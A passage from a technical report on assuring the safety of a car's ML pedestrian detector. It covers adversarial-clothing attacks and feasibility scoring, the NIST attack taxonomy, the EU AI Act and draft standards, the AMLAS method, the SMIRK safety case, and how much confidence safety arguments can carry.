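7. Treatment. It avoids the risk by removing the feature, reduces it, shares it (for example through insurance) or retains it and records why. Here it could reduce the risk by having the sensor sign its messages.

*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* proposes combining the STRIDE checklist with CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns, to find threats and attack paths. This makes the search more systematic, but a team will still miss an attack that fits neither STRIDE nor CAPEC.

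### An attack that breaks into nothing

The jacket also has an attack path. Someone computes a pattern, prints it and gets a pedestrian to wear it, but no step involves the car's electronics. The camera delivers an accurate image, the network runs with its original parameters, and its output, "no pedestrian", reaches the braking software unaltered. A team that checks only whether messages and programs are intact will find nothing wrong, so it also has to list the correctness of the network's output as an asset. Signed messages and firewalls won't help against the jacket, so the team has to consider retraining the network, using the radar or lowering the car's speed.

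Feasibility is harder to rate. One method in the annexes of ISO/SAE 21434 rates attacks by the access they require. An attack over a network rates high, and one that needs physical access to the vehicle rates very low. The jacket requires neither kind of access. An assessor who chooses "physical" because a jacket is a physical object would give one of the easiest attacks the lowest rating.

Another method adds points for what the attacker needs. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, and 25 or more means very low. The same jacket can get very different totals:

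| What the attacker needs | Attacker needs the carmaker's network | Attacker uses a public detector | Attacker buys the jacket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | None: 0 |
| Knowledge of the car | Strictly confidential: 11 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
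| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 34, very low | 10, high | 0, high |

The team can't tell from points whether a pattern computed on a public detector will fool this particular car, so they have to test it. When Wang and colleagues tried such patterns on commercial cars, only 2 of 30 tests succeeded, so the middle column may overstate the danger. Once anyone sells a working pattern, the last column applies, however hard the pattern was to design.

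BSI's *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology* proposes a new international standard, ISO/IEC 25959, to adapt this kind of table to image recognition. Laboratories that certify the security of products are supposed to search published research for possible attacks. For 2022 to 2024, the proposal counts about 2,750 papers with "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. A laboratory can't read them all, so the proposal would filter them by risk:

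- For low-risk products, testers would try attacks that need little or no knowledge of the product, and skip those for which the attacker has to train a model.
- For products such as automated cashiers, they would concentrate on physical attacks that have worked in the real world.
- For autonomous driving, they would assume an attacker with full knowledge of the network and its defences. They would also make promising digital attacks robust to changes in camera view and lighting.

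The driving case comes closer than the other documents to specifying which attacks a car's detector should face. The filter for low-risk products is weaker, because an attacker who buys a finished patch doesn't have to train anything. ISO/SAE PAS 8475, a companion to ISO/SAE 21434, covers cybersecurity assurance levels and targeted attack feasibility, and may help teams decide how capable an attacker to assume. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) lists it as under publication.

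### NIST's taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST report also known as AI 100-2, gives security and machine-learning specialists the common names for attacks that they need to exchange results. It classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For models that predict or classify, the main types are evasion (altering an input to a finished model), poisoning (tampering with the training data or the model) and privacy attacks (extracting information about the data or the model). The report covers generative AI separately. The jacket is an evasion attack, and the contractor's mislabelled jackets in the FMEA example are poisoning.

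Vassilev and colleagues regard three kinds of defence against evasion as resilient enough to be promising: training on attacked inputs, randomised smoothing and formal verification. All three reduce accuracy or take extra computing time, and they treat building a model that is both accurate and resistant to evasion as an open problem. The manufacturer of the invented car therefore can't count on removing the jacket attack by retraining, and has to plan for some attacks to succeed.

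The taxonomy is voluntary and sets no pass mark. Vassilev and colleagues intend it to inform other standards and practice guides.

### Three ways to assess robustness

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks to both accidental and deliberate changes. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, describe the three kinds of method in Part 1, a technical report:

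- Statistical methods measure how far performance drops from a reference set when testers disturb the inputs. Corruption suites work this way.
- Formal methods prove a property mathematically, as the tools for ACAS Xu do, but only under restrictive assumptions.
- Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. Driving a car towards a dummy in the jacket is one example.

Part 2 describes formal methods in more detail. Tamponi and colleagues expected a planned Part 3 to cover adversarial robustness and distribution shift. The series helps a team choose and describe a test but doesn't set a general limit on how many errors a network may make.

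A limit on only the drop in performance would be a poor safety requirement. Suppose a standard allowed the miss rate to rise by at most 2 percentage points in fog. A detector that misses 30 percent of pedestrians in clear weather and 31 percent in fog would pass, while one that misses 1 percent in clear weather and 4 percent in fog would fail, although it is far safer in both conditions.

### Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act

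The AI Act makes some of this testing a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them, take measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand and suited to the system's purpose.

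Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) lists paragraph 4, on resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, as separate duties. Paragraph 5 includes measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make the model err, which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

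In a system under the Act, a detector that misses people wearing reflective strips would therefore raise a question under paragraph 4, and one that misses people wearing a printed pattern would raise a question under paragraph 5. This separates the two failures, as safety and security files do, even if the same weakness causes both. The provider can consider them together under Article 9, because the risk assessment it requires covers the whole system.

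The Act supplies no metrics or acceptable values, which is why Tamponi and colleagues call its requirements vague. But Article 9 still requires the provider to choose a threshold before the test, so it can't run the jacket test, see 42 misses in 60 approaches and then declare a 70 percent miss rate acceptable.

Under the Act's 2024 text, these articles apply directly to AI that is a safety component of a product such as a lift or medical device, or is itself such a product, if the law for that product requires an outside body to assess it. Software that checks retinal photographs for eye disease can fall into this group. The articles also apply directly to certain listed uses, including safety components in the management of road traffic.

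A different part of the Act covers cars, civil aircraft, trains and ships. EU lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules under each sector's existing laws, but Articles 9 and 15 don't bind manufacturers directly. The maker of the invented car therefore has to follow vehicle approval law, and Article 15 would affect it only if those rules changed.

The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, expected the high-risk duties to begin in August 2026, but a July 2026 amendment postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Manufacturers should check the amended annexes before relying on the 2024 list of products.

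### European standards in draft

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the details. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write these standards at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then reviews each standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

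Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, reports that by July 2026 the quality management standard, EN 18286, had been published, but those on risk management and cybersecurity were still in development. The Commission has also requested specifications for robustness, but none of the major European projects listed in the sheet has robustness in its title.

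The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is the most relevant to attacks. CEN and CENELEC sent it to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. It supports Article 15(5), and its clauses on adversarial testing cover the choice of attacks, the design of the test and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which fits faint pixel noise better than a pattern covering a whole jacket, but its broader definition of model evasion includes such a pattern.

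The draft also has a clause on acceptance criteria, but the contents list puts it on the same page as two other testing clauses and the start of the documentation requirements, so there is little room for separate limits for medical devices, traffic control and other products. The provider may replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable with another measure if it justifies the change in its documentation. This flexibility is useful for systems on which standard attacks don't work, but an assessor has to make sure that a provider doesn't use it to avoid an attack that is very effective against its system.

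*prEN 18282* (CEN and CENELEC, 2026) is due to be published on 12 January 2027, less than eleven months before the first high-risk duties apply. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final vote after a positive consultation, in which case comments would wait for the next version. If they do this with prEN 18282, a complaint that its attack tests are too vague would not change the first edition.

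In January 2026, ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, announced EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for the whole life of an AI system (ETSI, 2026). HackerOne, which sells security tests, reports in *Europe's New AI Security Standard* that the standard requires security testing before release, including under adversarial conditions. An Estonian catalogue entry for ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists no linked EU directive or regulation, so a company shouldn't assume that following the standard satisfies the AI Act.

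A separate ETSI technical report, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI*, describes many attacks, such as DeepFool and the Square attack, and groups them by how much the attacker knows. A tester can choose attacks from the report, but still has to decide which are relevant and how long to run them.

### UN rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists it as Regulation 185. CTV News notes that the rules don't cover assisted systems, so they don't apply to the invented car, which has a driver.

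The regulation relies on a safety management system at the manufacturer, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are on the road. A co-chair of the drafting group said at a meeting in March, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that it relies on these more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The forum also developed a parallel global technical regulation for countries with other approval systems. It combines simulation, track tests and road tests.

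*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case in the January draft of that parallel text. The manufacturer has to present claims, arguments and evidence that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. It also has to show that its simulations are credible, and authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

An authority could use this power to ask for a test with patterned clothing, but another could ask for a different test or none. An accompanying guidance document is meant to make authorities apply the rules more consistently. It was still a draft in spring 2026, and the drafters planned to submit a revised version to a September meeting.

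### Should a standard fix the pass mark?

The documents do not specify which attacks to run, how strong they must be or what result is good enough. Suppose two companies test the same camera network. One computes a pattern on a public detector, prints it on an A4 sheet and accepts a miss rate of up to 10 percent in 20 approaches. The other computes a pattern on the actual network, covers a whole jacket with it and accepts no misses in 60 approaches. The first may approve a network that the second rejects, and both can describe their work as adversarial testing at an appropriate level.

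A fixed threshold would make the two results comparable and prevent a company from choosing a test it expects to pass. UN Regulation No. 152 already sets such limits for automatic emergency braking in cars. It specifies the test speeds and the maximum speed at which a car may hit the dummy. Small manufacturers might also welcome a fixed threshold, since they may not have the specialists to derive and defend their own.

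Tamponi and colleagues argue against uniform requirements because robustness depends on which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes could disturb it. They compare two medical image classifiers, one for kidney cancer and one for signs of tuberculosis. Researchers tested the first with six attacks at three strengths each, and the second on X-rays from a different country. The comparison shows that researchers choose different tests, but not that the two products need different ones, since a hospital could face both attacks and unfamiliar patients with either. The limit for the invented car's camera is better evidence for their conclusion, because it depends on how many of the camera's misses share a cause with the radar's.

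Fixed tests also become less useful over time, because researchers design new attacks and manufacturers can tune their cars to the known ones. Even without tuning, a pass may be a poor guide to performance in other conditions. The Honda CR-V's good night-test rating, for example, did little to predict how it would respond to reflective strips.

Tamponi and colleagues propose a compromise in which general standards would set shared principles, standards for each field would name the relevant disturbances, and the standards bodies would maintain a repository of current methods. Providers could suggest additions, but someone independent would have to vet them, because providers might otherwise promote the tests on which their products do well.

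These objections apply mainly to fixed miss rates for components and fixed attack patterns. A standard could instead specify the test procedure and the result the whole car must achieve. It could require testers to compute new patterns with full access to the car's network, put them on a dummy and drive the car towards it at set speeds. If the car stopped in time on all of 59 independent approaches, drawn at random from the patterns and conditions in the test, the testers could claim with 95 percent confidence that it fails on fewer than 5 percent of such approaches. Regulators would still have to decide whether a 5 percent failure rate is acceptable when the frequency of attacks is unknown. But every manufacturer's car would be tested against the same method of attack, and no manufacturer could prepare for a particular pattern.

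## How is the evidence combined into an assurance case?

An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Standards such as UL 4600 require one. For the invented car, it has to connect the hazard analyses, fault tree, road tests and attack tests so that an assessor can check whether together they justify selling the car.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

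A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the camera channel misses at most 9 pedestrians in 10,000 encounters". Evidence is a record that supports the claim, such as a report of 3,300 encounters without a miss. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, the encounters were drawn at random from the operational profile, and a camera with a higher miss rate would probably have missed someone. The context limits the claim to certain conditions, such as city streets without snow. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) states that under UL 4600, an argument is valid only if evidence supports every claim and the evidence rests on factual, objective data.

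A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) mentions two kinds, rebutting and undercutting. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a new test in which the camera misses 20 people in rain capes. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support the claim. If all 3,300 encounters took place in dry weather, the claim may still be true, but the test no longer supports it.

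Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, in one of two notations. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a claim is called a goal and appears in a rectangle. A strategy explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a solution refers to the evidence. Other symbols mark context, assumptions and justifications, and a diamond marks a part that still needs to be developed. The other notation is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which uses the three elements in its name.

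### What AMLAS requires at each stage

The best-known method for ML components is the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which divides the work into six stages. At the end of each stage, the team applying the method fills in a GSN template to produce part of the argument.

1. Scoping. The team decides which of the system's safety requirements the ML component must meet. The wording does not yet mention any machine-learning metric: "when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the component shall identify pedestrians on or close to it".
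2. Safety requirements. The team turns this into measurable requirements for performance and robustness, and has experts or a simulation check that they preserve the original intent.
3. Data. It produces requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, a justification of those requirements, three datasets, a log of how it made them, and validation results. The developers use the first two datasets. They never see the third, the verification data, which other people collect in order to push the model to breaking point.
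4. Model learning. The developers deliver the model, a log of their decisions and the results of their own tests.
5. Verification. People who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the model or prove properties of it, and record how they kept the verification data secret.
6. Deployment. The team integrates the model, tests the whole system in realistic scenarios and keeps a log of the errors it expects, so that other parts of the system can respond to them.

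AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. Its first template includes an explicit assumption that the system's safety requirements are correct, and the safety case for the whole car has to justify that assumption. Security requirements belong in stage 2 only if they affect safety. The printed jacket affects safety, so a team using AMLAS should write a requirement for it in stage 2.

Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) published a peer-reviewed journal version of the method, *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*. Other researchers are writing templates for newer designs. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) covers a model that combines vision, language and action, and notes that most work on templates emphasises reuse, which saves effort and can improve quality. Reuse can also carry over a number that nobody derived for the new system,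 as the next example shows.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian emergency brake that runs only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, by Markus Borg and colleagues, presents the complete AMLAS safety case for its ML component. The radar reports any object that the car would reach in less than 4 seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and a monitor checks that the image resembles the training data. The car brakes only if every check succeeds, so unlike in the invented car, there is no backup if the network misses a pedestrian.

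The operational design domain is deliberately limited to a rural road on a clear day, with a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian. The simulator supplied eight human figures and five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes. Each human figure appeared in 616 scenarios that varied speed, angle and distance. The developers trained the network on three of the figures. A separate company led the verification, using 208,884 images of three other figures (a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker) and two shapes.

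| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False reports per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone makes too many false reports, so SMIRK needs the monitor. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and it rejects those it reconstructs badly. It rejected every cube and pyramid within 80 metres, but it also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

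The published tables show that 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were of the construction worker, a figure absent from the training data. All three pedestrian figures appear in the same scenarios, so about 29,000 images show him within 50 metres, and the monitor rejected him in about 9 percent of them. That is above the 7 percent limit, which SMIRK meets only on average over the three figures. The safety case nevertheless treats children as the most difficult group. The effect could be worse on the road, because once SMIRK has rejected an object, it never accepts it again.

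The requirement in the last row of the table allows two or more misses in at most 1 percent of sequences, but the test report applies a limit of 3 percent without explaining the change. With the monitor on, SMIRK fails the written requirement, yet the independent verification concluded that it met every requirement. The 93 percent figure in the first row also has a weak basis. Borg and colleagues took it from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked in tests that it suited SMIRK, rather than deriving it from a tolerable rate of collisions.

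In tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and for none of the shapes. It still hit the pedestrian twice, once at almost full speed. Both runs count as passes because the top requirement is only that the car start braking. The team repeated the scenarios with small random changes, and SMIRK passed again. Even if all 50 pedestrian runs had been random draws, they would only support the claim that the failure rate is below about 6 percent. The construction worker appears in eight of them. If SMIRK failed to brake for him on 9 percent of approaches, it would still brake in all eight runs about half the time.

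Borg and colleagues admit several limits in their assurance case. The simulated backgrounds hardly vary, every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and the monitor is so unreliable at close range that they switched it off below 10 metres. Because the partner companies feared liability, the team also removed most records of who had contributed what, which an assessor would normally want to see. They leave attacks to future work.

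### An argument for the invented car

Suppose that the team has retrained the invented car's camera network and that it has completed 3,300 random encounters without a miss. The top claim is that, within its operational design domain, the car fails to brake in at most 1 of 100,000 encounters with a pedestrian. Six smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
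|---|---|---|---|
| The team knows how the car can fail to brake | FMEA worksheet, STPA scenarios | Nobody listed the man whom the network misses in every fifth image | A second team's analysis; a count of road-test failures that were not on the list |
| The car meets its limit if the camera misses at most 9 in 10,000 | Fault tree, radar and brake tests | Camera and radar miss the same people | Tests of both sensors in the same encounters |
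| The camera misses at most 9 in 10,000 | 3,300 encounters without a miss | Most test drives were in dry weather | Comparison with weather and trip records; more encounters in rain |
| Attacks do not push the camera over its limit | Jacket test with 42 misses in 60 approaches; a survey of shops | A shop starts selling the pattern | Retraining, then a test with newly computed patterns |
| The car stops in time if either sensor reports the person in time | Closed-loop simulation, track tests | Detections flicker more on the road than in the simulator | Track tests recreated in the simulator and compared image by image |
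| These claims stay true after the sale | Runtime monitor, fleet data, tests after each update | A car keeps no record of a person whom neither sensor detects | Review of recordings in which the driver braked hard and the car did not |

Comparing the results shows a gap that no single test would reveal. The third claim uses the camera's whole allowance of 9 misses in 10,000, which leaves none for misses caused by the jacket in the fourth claim. If the team reserves half of the allowance for attacks, it must show that the ordinary miss rate is below 4.5 in 10,000, which takes about 6,700 encounters without a miss.

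Answering one defeater can also change the target in another row. To find out whether the sensors miss the same people, testers could collect camera misses from ordinary driving and check whether the radar detected the person each time. If it did in all 59 of 59 cases, they could say with 95 percent confidence that the radar misses fewer than 5 percent of the people whom the camera misses. The fault tree would then allow the camera a miss rate of 0.000009 / 0.05, or 1.8 in 10,000, and the test would grow to about 16,600 encounters, before any allowance for attacks.

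The first defeater will never disappear completely, because a second team can overlook the same hazard. Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, allows for this. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that the team must defeat or mitigate a defeater, or present it openly as a residual doubt that someone has to accept before the system goes into use.

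### How confident should the assessor be?

An assessor can judge confidence qualitatively by recording, for each link, which defeaters the team has answered, which remain and how serious those are. A count alone is a poor summary because a team that has answered five of six defeaters may have left the most important one unanswered.

Other methods quantify confidence in the argument. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) computes confidence values over a GSN safety case for an object detector in automated valet parking, and links them to evidence about the model and its operating conditions. The 2026 paper on runtime updates uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, three numbers that add up to 1. This distinguishes a claim with little evidence from one with mixed evidence. For example,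 eight successful tests leave a lot of uncertainty, while 400 successes and 400 failures leave almost none.

Multiplying the confidence in each claim can be misleading. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent confident in each of the six claims above. The product is 0.95⁶, or 74 percent. If she splits the first claim into ten smaller ones and assigns 95 percent to each, the product falls to 0.95¹⁵, or 46 percent, even though the car and the evidence are the same.

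Multiplication also assumes that the claims are independent, but claims that rely on the same simulator tend to be right or wrong together. If the assessor doesn't know how the six claims are related, she can say only that her confidence that all six are true lies between 70 percent (100 minus six times 5) and 95 percent. When several pieces of evidence support one claim, assuming independence can overstate confidence. If two tests each leave 10 percent doubt, multiplying gives 1 percent, but the doubt is still close to 10 percent if both tests used the same faulty labels. None of these figures accounts for unidentified hazards.

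*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study, found little evidence that any proposed calculation would give trustworthy results when used by practising safety engineers. Proponents of these calculations usually present one example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment. Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that no single measurement can express confidence, and Assurance 2.0 leaves any threshold to the people who use it. A calculated value can still help show which link in the argument has weakened since the last review, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to sell the car.

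### Do safety cases confirm what their authors already believe?

The main criticism of safety cases is that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) calls Nancy Leveson, the developer of STPA, probably the most prominent critic, and lists this confirmation bias first among the problems she sees.

The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched an exposed hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The judge who led the inquiry recounts the accident in a speech (Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). The Nimrod's safety case had been completed 18 months before the accident. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of his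 report quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers, and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

This is strong evidence that a safety case can fail in the way Leveson fears. It is weaker evidence against safety cases in general, because the inquiry described this one as the best opportunity to prevent the accident and did not recommend abolishing the practice. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the inquiry proposed calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand. One accident also doesn't show that another method would have found the hot pipe. Peter Ladkin, a safety researcher, asked on a mailing list why the engineers who approve civil aircraft don't suffer badly from the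 same bias, if it is such a big problem (Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*). Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection, but note that nobody has established whether most other safety activities are effective either. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic and cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a safety case without the bias.

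Independent people can review the case, but they may not catch its faults. The summary in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* records that the Nimrod team had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but QinetiQ did not prevent the failure. SMIRK's separate test team likewise approved a result that missed the written limit. Independent review probably helps more if reviewers are asked to find faults, and if they start from the original requirements instead of the developers' summary.

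*Assurance 2.0* (2020) makes this task part of its method. Users search systematically for defeaters, and write counterclaims and whole counter-cases arguing that the system is unsafe. For the invented car, one engineer could be assigned to argue that the camera and radar miss the same people, with a budget for tests to prove it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) covers how to characterise and manage the defeaters found, and some researchers now use language models to propose them. To measure how well the method works, researchers could plant known flaws in several safety cases and count how many one group of reviewers finds with the method and another finds without it.

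Field data provide a check that depends less on anyone's attitude. The safety case for the car predicts at most 1 failure to brake in 100,000 encounters with pedestrians. If the cars meet 10 million pedestrians in their first year, the manufacturer should expect no more than about 100 failures. If investigators confirm 150, chance is very unlikely to explain the excess, and the team has to find out which of the six claims was false. A low count would be less informative, because the cars do not record pedestrians whom neither sensor detects.
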